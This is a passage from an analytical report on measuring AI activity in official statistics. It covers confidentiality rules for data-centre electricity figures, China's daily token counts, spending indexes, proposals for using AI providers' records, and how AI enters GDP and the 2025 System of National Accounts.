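The office has to suppress the 40, since it is one company's consumption. But a reader could recover it from the first row, as 60 − 20, so the office also suppresses the 20. This is called secondary suppression. A reader could still recover the 40 from the cloud column, as 80 − 30 − 10, so the office suppresses the 30 too. A reader could also recover the 20 from the colocation column, as 85 − 50 − 15, and then the 40 from the first row, so the office suppresses the 50 as well.

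Protecting one number has meant withholding three others, and only the South's figures are still shown in detail. Even so, a reader can tell that the company uses at most 60 GWh, the total for the East.

### When a total reveals the largest operator

A published total can reveal roughly how much electricity one operator uses, even when several contribute to it. Suppose three operators in a region use 70, 25 and 5 units, and the office publishes the total of 100. The second operator can subtract its own 25 and learn that the other two use 75 together, so the largest uses at most 75, which is 7% above the true figure of 70. If the second operator knows that the third is small, it can estimate the largest operator's use more closely.

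Statistical offices often test for this with the p% rule. They add up the consumption of every operator except the two largest, and if the sum is less than p% of the largest operator's consumption, the total is unsafe to publish. Here the sum is 5 and the largest operator's consumption is 70, a ratio of about 7%, so an office that set p at 10 would withhold the total, while one that set it at 5 would publish it. Many offices keep their value of p secret because knowing it would help an outsider narrow down a suppressed figure.

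A rule that only required three contributors would miss the problem. A total from three operators of equal size would be much safer to publish, because each could estimate another's consumption only as somewhere between zero and twice its true value.

Companies' own announcements can also reveal protected figures. If the second and third operators both published their consumption in the region, anyone could subtract their combined 30 from the total of 100 to get the largest operator's exact figure.

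### Alternatives to leaving figures blank

Combining regions is the most common alternative. If a neighbouring region has operators that use 60, 40 and 30 units, the combined total is 230. Even the operator that uses 60 would learn only that the others use 170 between them, and could infer almost nothing about the largest operator's use. But grid capacity shortages are local, so figures for a wider area are less useful to planners. A small country may also have no wider area to use. The CSO notes that a small number of data centres account for most of Ireland's data-centre consumption, and it publishes only national figures.

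An office can also publish a range. If it gave the total as 80 to 120 instead of 100, the second operator could work out only that the largest uses no more than 95, which is 36% above its actual use. But total consumption could then grow by 44%, from 82 to 118, without changing the published range.

Delaying publication makes the data less valuable to competitors, who care more about this year's capacity than capacity from three years ago. Delay doesn't meet the legal duty by itself, because an old figure can still identify a company. It is also least useful for data that governments need urgently.

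Consent can be a more precise solution. In the example, only the largest operator needs to agree, because the total exposes the other two much less. The largest can subtract its own 70 from the total, but it learns only that the second uses at most 30, which is 20% above the true figure. However, an operator can agree one year and refuse the next, leaving a gap in the series.

Secure access lets approved researchers analyse individual records in a controlled environment, where staff check that nothing taken out identifies a company. Researchers could study how efficiency differs between sites without the office publishing any site's data. EIA appears to be preparing for such access, since it published a notice in February on data security requirements for users (EIA, 2026). Secure access helps few people, though, and can't replace public totals. Publishing the regular series for wider areas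 and offering secure access for detailed research is probably the most dependable combination. The office could add local figures where operators consent.

### The dispute over disclosure

Operators say they keep the details of their electricity use secret because they consider them proprietary. A rival that knew how much electricity a site used could estimate how many chips it contained and how heavily they were used. Colocation companies also hold information about their customers' businesses. Some owners conceal the locations of their sites for security.

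These reasons are stronger for some data than for others. Outsiders can already estimate the capacity of many large sites from satellite images and planning documents, so publishing it would reveal little to a determined competitor. It is much harder for outsiders to tell how heavily a company uses its chips, so the commercial case for protecting that information is stronger.

The public-interest case is mainly about the electricity grid. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how 60 data centres in Virginia switched to their own generators at the same time after voltage fluctuations. Grid operators had to cut power-station output quickly to avoid wider outages. Maksimov argues that planners without good data have to keep more power in reserve, and that customers pay for it. She cites a 2024 review of 13 major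 AI data-centre operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company.

This is a strong case for collecting the data, but not always for publishing it. Grid operators need details of individual sites, sometimes second by second, and could receive them in confidence. Residents and legislators need local totals to judge how data centres affect electricity bills and investment. Neither group needs to know how heavily a particular company used its servers on a given day.

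### Electricity as a measure of AI

Electricity is a durable unit for a long series, and it reflects activity better than China's total in EFLOPS does, because an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one. But data centres use electricity for other work besides AI, such as storing files, streaming video and processing bank payments, and none of the published Irish figures breaks consumption down by use.

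Data-centre electricity use in Ireland has been a poor proxy for the growth of AI. It grew by 31% in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, and by 20% in 2023. It then grew by 10% in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips was more than doubling each year. Most of those chips went to other countries, and Ireland's data centres also did much work unrelated to AI. An analyst relying on the Irish figures would have wrongly concluded that AI growth was slowing during a period of rapid expansion.

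Each generation of chips also does more computation per kilowatt-hour. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic and maximum power.

| Chip | Speed | Maximum power | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 TFLOPS | 400 watts | 2.8 billion billion |
| H100 (2022) | 989 TFLOPS | 700 watts | 5.1 billion billion |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 TFLOPS | 1,000 watts | 8.1 billion billion |

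An electricity series will usually understate the growth of AI compute, because chips and cooling become more efficient. A data centre that replaced its A100s with B200s could do almost three times as much computation with the same electricity, though the real gain depends on how well the software uses the chips. Better cooling has a smaller effect. If a site's PUE falls from 1.5 to 1.2, its computers get 25% more electricity from the same total.

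Estimating the number of AI answers from electricity use is harder still. Maksimov compares a 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query with a 2025 estimate of 0.3. The earlier estimate assumed older chips, longer texts and a model that uses all its parameters for every word. One gigawatt-hour could power about 330 million queries under the earlier estimate, or 3.3 billion under the later one.

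Maksimov wants operators to report electricity for AI training and for answering users' requests separately. This would be useful, but the same chips can do both in one day, and two companies might divide the total differently. It would be simpler to ask operators how much electricity goes to servers with AI chips, and which chip models those servers contain. Most operators could answer from their meters and equipment lists, though colocation companies would have to ask their customers. A statistical office could then use the chip models to estimate how much computation the electricity powered.

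## Tokens, spending and provider records as measures of AI use

AI companies meter their customers' use because they charge many of them by the token. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. These records are quick to compile, don't depend on managers knowing what their staff are doing, and can be more detailed than a survey. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 report by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, says that about 28% of state-level figures in the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey are missing because of disclosure control. But a token is not a fixed unit like a kilowatt-hour, and no company has records of everyone's use.

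### China's daily token count

China's National Data Administration publishes a national count of the tokens that AI models process each day. According to the People's Daily article *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (王, 2026), the agency describes a token as the smallest unit of information that a large model handles. The figures below come from that article, TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025), 刘 and 刘's *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (2026), and TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

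| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| Early 2025 | just over 1 trillion |
| End of June 2025 | more than 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | more than 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | more than 500 trillion |

The Administration does not appear to have published its method. The rules for its compulsory annual survey of data resources, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), set out every form and definition. Technology companies report how many large models they have and how often people use them each week, but no form covers tokens. The Administration nevertheless included token figures in its report on the 2025 survey. It may have changed the forms or collected the counts separately.

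China's daily token count has no published method, so it isn't an official statistic in the usual sense, although officials use it like one. TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026) reports that a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics quoted the March figure at a government briefing on the economy.

The published figures are hard to reconcile. The Administration's total for 2025 was about 21,100 trillion tokens. If daily use rose steadily from 1 trillion in January to 30 trillion at the end of June, the first half of the year accounts for about 2,800 trillion. The other 18,300 trillion would need an average of 99 trillion a day from July to December, which is almost the year-end daily figure. Daily use would have had to triple in July and then barely grow for five months. It seems more likely that the June figure covered fewer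 companies or fewer kinds of use than the later ones. In that case, the series has an unmarked break, and part of the growth in 2025 came from wider coverage.

There may be another break in the series in 2026. The count grew by about 40% in the first three months of the year and then more than tripled in the next three. TechNode does not say who compiled the June figure, and 邢 (2026), writing in the newspaper China City News in September, still used the March figure.

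Much of the total comes from one company. In April 2026 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said that its Doubao model alone processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. The newsletter attributes the high volume mainly to AI-generated video. Video isn't made of words, so the model's developer has to decide how many tokens to count for each second, and a different choice could noticeably change the national count.

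The newsletter also compares China's total with American companies' figures, including the roughly 14 trillion tokens a day that Google processed in late 2025 for programs that connect directly to its models. That figure excludes Google's own products. In October 2025 Google put the total for all its products at 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day, which is about three times as many. Comparing the narrower figure with China's total therefore greatly overstates China's lead.

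### Why the same task can use more tokens

Developers split text into tokens in different ways. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it gave the example of a Chinese sentence that took 24 tokens, down from 34. If everyone writing in Chinese switched to the new model and saw the same reduction, their token count would fall by 29% with no change in what they wrote.

Long conversations raise token counts because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of ten exchanges contains 5,000 tokens, but the model processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 5,000 = 27,500. Many providers store the repeated text so that the model doesn't have to process it in full, and they charge less for it. These providers must decide whether to include the stored text in their token counts.

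Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Users see little or none of this text, but providers usually charge for it. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, use even more tokens because they look things up, call other software and reread their material at each step.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft 1,000 claims letters a day. In the first year, a chatbot reads each claim and writes the letter. In the second year, an agent calls a model five times for each letter, and the model reads an average of 3,000 tokens per call.

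| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens read per letter | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Hidden reasoning per letter | 0 | 4,000 |
| Instructions to other software per letter | 0 | 500 |
| Tokens in the finished letter | 500 | 500 |
| Total per letter | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total per day | 2 million | 20 million |

The insurer now uses ten times as many tokens to send the same number of letters. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to $1 over the same period, its daily bill would stay at $20.

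The extra tokens may still be worth having if the agent checks each letter against the customer's policy. They also take computing power, so a token count gives a rough idea of the load on data centres, although a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. A token count is a poor measure of how many tasks people give to AI.

Some evidence suggests that tokens per task have been rising. 邢 reports that, according to a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, agents' token use overtook people's direct use in February 2026 and was five times as high by August. On those figures, total use could have tripled in six months with no increase in people's direct use.

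At one company in Guizhou province, token use and orders first rose together, and then token use grew faster. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) reports that both rose about fourfold between January and April 2026. Daily tokens went from almost 3 billion to almost 12 billion, and orders from about 70,000 to 280,000. By late summer, 邢 put the company's token use at 40 to 50 billion a day, roughly 15 times the January level. Orders would have had to reach about a million to keep pace, but 邢's article puts them only in the hundreds of thousands.

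Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said the rise in token use fully demonstrated that AI development had entered a stage of rapid growth and that its uses were deepening (陈, 2026, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*). He may be right, but the count would also have risen if agents had used more tokens to do the same work. Subsidies could also raise the count. Since July, companies in Guizhou have been able to claim up to 500,000 yuan towards the tokens they buy, which gives them less reason to economise.

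### The Ramp AI Index

Spending records avoid the problem of defining a token. In January 2026, the corporate-card company Ramp reported that 46.6% of businesses had paid for AI in December 2025. Ramp's index rose from 6.6% in early 2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to Goldschlag.

The index covers Ramp's own customers, not a random sample of businesses. It misses free tools, AI that staff pay for themselves, and AI bundled with other software. Only 4.3% of the businesses paid Google for AI, and Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts those that use Google's Gemini models through their ordinary office subscriptions.

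Ramp is a vendor with an index to promote, but its criticism of the Census Bureau's old question was well founded. It quotes the Bureau's account of its interviews, which found that some firms had answered no because they did not see themselves as producing goods or services. With the new wording, the Bureau's rate was still only about 18%, below Ramp's. Ramp counts only businesses that pay for AI, which should make its rate lower than the Bureau's. Its higher rate probably reflects who its customers are, along with some use that the survey still misses.

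Goldschlag argues that Ramp's data can't show national trends without proper reweighting. Giving more weight to customers from underrepresented industries and size classes would help, but a restaurant that manages its expenses with new software may be more likely to pay for AI than a similar restaurant that doesn't, and weighting by industry or size wouldn't correct for that. The mix of customers also changes as Ramp grows. A second index for a fixed group of customers would show how much of the increase came from existing customers rather than new ones.

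The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask about spending on AI technologies in its 2025 round. The results will be slow to appear, since by mid-2026 the Bureau had published results only for 2023, but they will let researchers check Ramp's sample against a representative one.

### What AI companies publish about their users

AI companies can see what people use their models for. Goldschlag summarises three studies from 2025 based on such records:

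- Anthropic matched conversations with its model Claude to a list of work tasks. Software development and writing made up about half of use. In 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.
- OpenAI found that writing was the most common work task in ChatGPT. Goldschlag's summary has work-related messages growing from 53% to more than 70% of the total, but this reverses the original finding, which was about messages unrelated to work.
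- Microsoft found that people most often, and most successfully, used its Copilot chatbot to create, process and communicate information. It used the results to score how well AI suits each occupation.

The figures by occupation describe tasks rather than people, because Anthropic classifies the text of a conversation and usually can't tell who wrote it. If a student asks Claude to fix a computer game, the conversation adds to the use recorded for programmers. The 36% also doesn't mean that most workers in those occupations use AI, since a few users could account for all the matching conversations.

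Anthropic has also published an index by country, which divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. In September 2025 Singapore scored about 4.6, meaning that its share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of that population. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, where models were processing tens of trillions of tokens a day. A single provider's records therefore cannot be used to rank countries by their overall use of AI.

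Combining the records of several providers can also count the same business more than once. In Ramp's December figures, 36.8% of businesses paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google. These add up to 57.8%, more than the 46.6% that paid for any AI, because many businesses paid more than one provider. Ramp can correct for this because it sees all of a customer's payments, but the overlap can't be worked out if each provider reports only its number of customers.

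### Proposals for official statistics

New, Meyjes and Carson (2025), in *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index*, proposed a national index based on providers' records. Brookings' *Counting AI*, by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, develops the idea. Providers would convert the tokens or queries they already meter into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, then remove all identities and send the government totals by industry and region. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could set rules for how providers measure and report tokens. Statisticians would then combine the totals with quarterly surveys of workers to produce a frequently updated index.

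The proposal doesn't give a formula for the common unit, which is the hardest part. Weighting tokens by price would make the index fall whenever providers cut prices, and weighting them by computation would make it fall when models became more efficient. Weighting them by value would be better in principle, but value depends on what the tokens are used for, which providers can't easily tell. The head of a Chinese state research institute told 邢 that a million tokens might be worth a few yuan in ordinary conversation and ten or even hundreds of times more in medicine or finance.

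If law firms switched from chatbots to agents as the insurer did, the index could rise tenfold while AI drafted the same number of contracts. This matters because Brookings suggests that a surge in one industry, such as legal services, could give early warning that jobs there are about to change. NIST could reduce the risk of misreading such a surge by having providers report new text, repeated text, hidden reasoning and finished output separately, so that data users could see which had grown.

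Two of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations concern AI companies' records. He wants the large developers to use one method for turning conversations into statistics on tasks, with help from the statistical agencies. He also wants more agreements under which AI companies share data on their business customers. The agencies would match these customers to their own records, under the confidentiality laws that already protect survey answers. Similarly, the Census Bureau already matches the businesses named on patents to its data on employers.

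The proposals differ over who should sort customers into industries. Brookings would have the providers do it, but Goldschlag doubts that they have enough information. Official industry codes apply to individual workplaces, whereas a provider may know only the company that pays the bill. A retailer's account, for example, might cover shops, warehouses and a software division.

Goldschlag's approach would also let an agency count a business only once if it appears on the customer lists of more than one provider, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is impossible if the providers send only totals. But providers would have to hand over their customers' names, which they are likely to resist more strongly than sending totals.

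Token counts are easier to add across providers than customer counts, as long as only one company reports each token. If a software company buys tokens from OpenAI and resells them inside its own product, both companies might report them. The rule for R&D would work here too. Only the company that runs the model would report the tokens, and it would state who paid for them.

### Supermarket scanner data as a precedent

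Statistical offices already use companies' sales records to measure consumer prices. Many supermarkets regularly send the national office barcode-scanner data showing the quantity and revenue for every product they sell. If a chain sells 1,000 jars of one coffee for €2,500, the average price is €2.50. The office calculates how much that price has changed a month later and combines thousands of such changes into an index. Statistics Netherlands began using supermarket scanner data in its consumer price index in 2002, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics in 2014.

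The statistical office and the retailer need a standing agreement on what each file contains, when it arrives, who may see it, and how much notice the retailer gives before changing its systems. An agreement with an AI company would need the same terms.

Products also change. If a manufacturer replaces a 200-gram jar with a 180-gram one at the same price, the new jar usually has a new barcode. An office that matched products only by barcode would miss the 11% rise in price per gram, so it has to link the two jars and adjust for weight. A new model that splits text into tokens differently creates a similar problem, but there is no fixed unit like the gram to adjust by. The agreement could require the developer to run the same sample of texts through the old and new models and report both token counts, which would give the office the overlap it needs to splice the series.

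An AI company that stops supplying data is harder for a statistical office to replace than a supermarket chain. If a chain withdraws, the office can send someone to its shops to record prices, or rely on other chains for a while, since competing shops' prices tend to move together. The office can't count tokens by visiting a data centre, and other AI companies' data are a less reliable substitute because the companies' growth rates differ widely.

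Suppose three AI providers process 60, 30 and 10 units in one year. The next year, the largest stops reporting to the statistical office and triples its volume to 180, while the others grow by 20%, to 36 and 12. The office can compare only the remaining two, whose total rises from 40 to 48. It would report growth of 20%, although the true total rose by 128%, from 100 to 228.

### Whether voluntary supply would be enough

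Data that providers supply voluntarily could probably support a pilot. A handful of companies account for much of AI use, so a statistical office would have few agreements to negotiate, and several of these companies already publish research on their users. A pilot would be a good way to test a common unit before any law required it.

Voluntary reporting is less suited to a permanent series, because companies have the most reason to withdraw when the figures matter most. Ramp reports that OpenAI's share of business customers fell in two of the three months before December 2025. A company that wanted to reassure investors could stop supplying data during such a decline, and the national figure would then miss the fall. Losing Doubao's data would remove most of China's count. Data centre operators have also responded poorly to the voluntary American surveys.

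Experience with scanner data also supports making supply compulsory. The French statistical office, INSEE, spent several years experimenting with data from retailers that had agreed to take part. A ministerial order in 2017 required large food retailers to supply their data, and INSEE began using the data in its price index in 2020. Since 2016 EU law has required businesses to provide scanner data for the harmonised consumer price index when the national office asks for it. A similar rule for AI could apply only to providers above a certain size, which would cover most commercial use without burdening small firms.

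Even a compulsory system would miss some use. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models themselves, so anyone can download one and run it on their own computers without the developer receiving any record. A national office may also be unable to require records from foreign providers. The office could ask about both in its business survey, which would at least show how many firms use AI that the providers' records leave out.

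## AI in the national accounts

The national accounts, from which statistical offices calculate GDP, already include most spending on AI, but under headings such as software and equipment. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, so readers cannot tell from them how much of this growth came from AI.

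### Where AI already appears in GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A firm's purchase of AI, like its purchase of software, adds to GDP directly if it is counted as investment, but not if it is counted as a running cost. The same AI system can therefore enter GDP in several ways, depending on who pays for it and how.

| Spending on AI | How statisticians record it |
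|---|---|
| Software licensed for more than a year | Investment in software |
| Software and R&D that a firm produces for itself | Investment, usually valued at cost |
| Data that a firm collects and uses for more than a year | Investment, under the 2025 rules |
| Chips and servers | Investment in equipment |
| Data-centre buildings | Investment in structures |
| A tractor or robot with AI built in | Investment in machinery |
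| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption |
| A firm's monthly chatbot subscription | Running cost |
| AI services sold to customers abroad | Exports |

AI can add to GDP even if nobody sells it. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telecommunications company that develops AI worth $50 for customer service and builds it into its own software, worth another $50. The accounts record $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in software, so GDP rises by $100.

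Free chatbots are harder to record. National accountants normally assume that paying customers or advertisers cover the cost of a free service, so its value is already included in other prices. That assumption fails when investors cover the cost. A developer that gives away a chatbot at a loss adds less to GDP than it spends providing it.

### AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

The 2008 version of the System of National Accounts (SNA), which most countries still use, does not mention AI. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, and most countries plan to apply it from around 2029 or 2030. The consultation draft of the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, the new chapter on digitalisation, defines AI as the capabilities of a computer program, or of a system controlled by one, that emulate human recognition, reasoning and communication. The definition also includes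 prediction.

*DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, proposed placing AI under software because AI consists of programs, which firms can sell separately or install in a machine. The asset class becomes "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems", and countries are encouraged to publish AI as an "of which" item within it. An "of which" item shows part of a total without subtracting it. If a country invests €100 billion in software, of which €20 billion is AI, the software figure remains €100 billion.

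The new SNA shows AI separately within an existing asset, although Coyle and Poquiz describe it as introducing AI "as a distinct asset". The AI item covers much less than most people would count as investment in AI. It leaves out servers, buildings, and AI built into a tractor, which is counted as part of the tractor. It could also leave out model training, since a developer may report that as R&D.

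The new draft rules partly settle whether renewable AI subscriptions are investment, which the older guidance on software left open. A one-year software licence that renews automatically counts as an asset, as a longer licence does, while a licence for less than a year counts as a service. A firm that switches from monthly to annual billing could therefore turn a running cost into investment and raise GDP, even though its staff use the same chatbot as before.

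### The cost of training data

Suppose a carmaker spends €2 million on labelled street photographs and €3 million on programming a vision system that learns from them. The photographs are a data asset because the firm can reuse them, so the SNA records €2 million of data and €3 million of AI. If the €2 million also counted towards the value of the AI, recorded investment would total €7 million, although the firm spent only €5 million.

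This prevents double counting but creates an inconsistency, which the working group acknowledged. A company that sold the same system would price it to recover the cost of the photographs. The AI could then enter the accounts at €5 million or more if a firm bought it, but at €3 million if the firm made it itself.

As an exception, the draft also allows the cost of a database to be included in the value of an AI program if the firm created the database solely to produce that program and can't reuse it. Two statistical offices could interpret "can't reuse" differently and publish different AI figures for similar firms. Total investment would usually be the same, so the "of which" item will be less comparable across countries than the total.

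Estimates of the value of data already differ far more than that. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) puts data investment at £287 billion to £303 billion, or 11–12% of the value added by the whole economy. The earlier BEA estimate of $186 billion for US businesses in 2021 was about 0.8% of US GDP. The British figure includes the public sector, but that can't explain a gap this large. The British study probably also counts much more of the work people do with data. Until countries agree on what counts as a data asset, reclassifying training costs from AI to data moves them into a less reliable figure.

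### What countries said in the consultation

The UN and its partner organisations consulted countries on the proposals in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, 2022) reports 48 replies from 46 economies. About a third of respondents thought AI in the accounts had little or no relevance to their country.

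| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of AI | 40 | 8 |
| AI as an "of which" item under software | 38 | 10 |
| Leaving training data out of AI's value | 38 | 10 |

Six of the ten EU respondents opposed the "of which" item, mostly because they doubted anyone could measure it. Canada expected firms to find it extremely hard to separate AI from software and R&D, and thought the split would be impossible to estimate for work firms do for themselves. Brazil had no data to show which workers produced software, AI or databases. Germany thought the subject had little relevance, because the accounts already covered AI and, apart from training data, the proposals would not affect GDP.

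France raised the problem of drift, arguing that it would be very hard to distinguish systems that qualify as AI from those that do not, "or that no longer do". The final definition does not solve this problem. For example, text-scanning software still fits the definition, although many managers would no longer report it as AI.

These are good reasons to expect a poor AI figure at first, but they also favour an "of which" item over a new top-level category. Suppose a country has €100 billion of software investment, including €20 billion of AI, and reclassifies €5 billion of that AI as ordinary software. The AI item falls to €15 billion and has a break in series, but software investment and GDP don't change. A country that can't separate AI from other software can leave the item blank and still publish a comparable total for software.

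A top-level AI category would probably combine software, servers and data. If a country adopted this category and later decided that €12 billion of the servers were used too much for other purposes to count as AI, it would have to move them back to equipment. Investment in equipment would appear to rise by €12 billion without any new purchases, and the AI and equipment series would both need revising.

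The United Kingdom wanted a separate industry class for AI companies and expected analysts to keep inventing their own ways of measuring the sector without one. Only seven respondents wanted such a class. The working group regarded AI more as a new product of existing businesses than as a new line of business. Much AI development happens inside firms that sell something else, so an industry class would count a company that makes only AI models but miss a bank's AI department.

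### An imported server in a US data centre

Most of the recent spending on AI has gone into data centres, which the "of which" item leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces this spending through the US national accounts and estimates that deploying a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million. About two thirds of that pays for the rack itself, and the rest for land, building, power, cooling and other infrastructure.

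Suppose an American company imports such a rack for $3 million and buys everything else at home for $1.5 million. (For simplicity, this treats the small amount spent on land as building work.) Investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so GDP rises by $1.5 million. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production included in the investment figure, and doesn't mean that the import made the United States poorer.

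The company then rents out the rack. At cloud companies' published prices, the rent would be $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and operating costs are about $0.2 million. The table uses the lower rent. The effect on GDP depends on the customer.

| Customer | How the rent is recorded | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm | Exports | +$6.6 million |
| A US government department | Government spending | +$6.6 million |
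| An AI developer training a model | Investment in R&D | +$6.6 million |
| A US carmaker running its factory | Running cost | None |

In the last case, the data centre's value added rises but the carmaker's falls by a similar amount, unless AI helps the carmaker sell more or save on something else.

At these prices, a fully used rack would pay for itself in about five to eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of around a year. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so actual rents may be lower than published prices.

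From this calculation, Carpinelli and colleagues expect new data centres to add about as much to GDP each year through their services as companies spent on building them. This estimate assumes that a large share of AI services goes to final users, but they had no data on that share. The United Nations draft instead describes cloud computing as mainly an input to other production. American exports of computer services, which include cloud services, were at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, far below the $350 billion annual revenue of the three largest cloud companies. Part of that revenue, however, came from data centres abroad. The direct effect on GDP may therefore be much smaller than Carpinelli and colleagues expect.

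### How much AI investment added to US growth

American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Some commentators concluded that AI was responsible for almost all US growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year.

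Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology products and found a much smaller contribution to growth.

| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth, annual rate | Technology investment minus imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6% | +0.3 points | +0.4 points |
| Second | 3.8% | +0.6 points | +1.7 points |
| Third | 4.3% | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |

Technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter, before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around 20% of growth over the nine months, though the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. Either share is large for a category that is about 4% of GDP, but consumer spending contributed about four times as much.

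The net figures also have weaknesses. They cover all information technology, because the accounts don't separate AI servers from office computers. The accounts may also record some AI servers as running costs instead of investment. If a server enters the country in March and goes into use in June, the accounts record an import and a rise in stocks in the first quarter, then the investment in the second. Subtracting imports from investment each quarter would then make AI's contribution too low in the first quarter and too high in the second. This may have affected the results, because many American firms were stockpiling imports ahead of new tariffs in early 2025.

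Carpinelli and colleagues also measured production by industry instead of spending, and found that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This figure includes the services that existing data centres sell and a great deal of work unrelated to AI. Neither approach shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI, since some of the builders and capital would have gone to other projects.

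GDP also doesn't subtract the value that equipment loses as it ages. A $3 million rack that lasts four years loses an average of $750,000 in value a year. Net domestic product subtracts this loss, which will be proportionally larger for AI chips than for most machinery or buildings because the chips become obsolete quickly.

### Thematic accounts in the United States and Britain

A thematic or satellite account brings together activity that the main accounts spread over many industries. It uses the same concepts as GDP, so statisticians can express the result as a share of GDP. For example, BEA estimated that the marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022.

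Highfill and colleagues proposed a similar account for AI in January 2025. Statisticians would choose the relevant products, estimate what share of each is AI, and use BEA's supply-use tables to calculate value added and employment by industry. Estimating the AI share is the difficult step, because the tables contain no product that consists only of AI, even though they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of circular-saw blade. Trade data combine AI chips with other chips, and company accounts often combine domestic and foreign production. BEA could buy market data from private firms, but those firms' methods would then affect an official figure.

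The choice of products to include will affect the result just as much. The 2025 proposal concentrated on chips, software, computer services and R&D, and treated data-centre construction as something one "could potentially argue" for including. In June 2026 BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, and listed data-centre construction and energy use among the activities involved (Arora, 2026). BEA does not appear to have published them by early December.

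Earlier in 2026, BEA economists Highfill and Samuels published estimates of AI's effects, which they made by applying a statistical model to industry data. In their main version, they found that AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs industries needed. The results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. The estimates don't measure the size of AI production.

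The OECD's method is quicker because it applies an estimated AI share to each category of existing investment data. If a country invests €20 billion in software and €30 billion in R&D, and the AI shares are 10% and 9%, AI investment is €2 billion plus €2.7 billion, or €4.7 billion. The method gives many countries a figure from data they already have, but its accuracy depends on the shares, which can go out of date quickly. In the American R&D survey, applying AI's 2019 share of business R&D to 2023 would have put AI R&D at about $22 billion, only a third of what companies reported. Shares borrowed from another country would carry a similar risk.

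Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) said in July 2026 that it aimed to make a clear recommendation by March 2027 on whether an AI account was feasible and worthwhile. By September it appeared to have largely decided that it was. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* states that the office will develop one and has already identified relevant products. The office probably still has to decide what the account should include and how soon it can be good enough to publish.

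ONS lists ownership as one of the problems. Under the new SNA, if a foreign company puts its own servers in a rented British data centre, the investment belongs to the owner's economy and Britain exports hosting services. If the company's British subsidiary owns the servers, the investment is British. A count of chips by location, like the OECD's cloud map, would be the same in both cases. An AI account that estimated investment from that count could therefore be wrong even if the count was perfect.

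ONS has already had to change a related definition. Stan (2026), in *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*, reports that a new measure put British investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025, three times the figure under the old measure. Under the new measure, investment fell by 4% from 2024 to 2025, but anyone who compared the new figure for 2025 with an old one for 2024 would have concluded that it had risen sharply.

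### Quality-adjusted prices and the experience with computers

To find out whether an economy is producing more, statisticians divide spending by a price index. The result is called volume, or "real" output. If spending on bread and its price both rise by 10%, the volume is unchanged. The calculation is much harder when the product itself changes.

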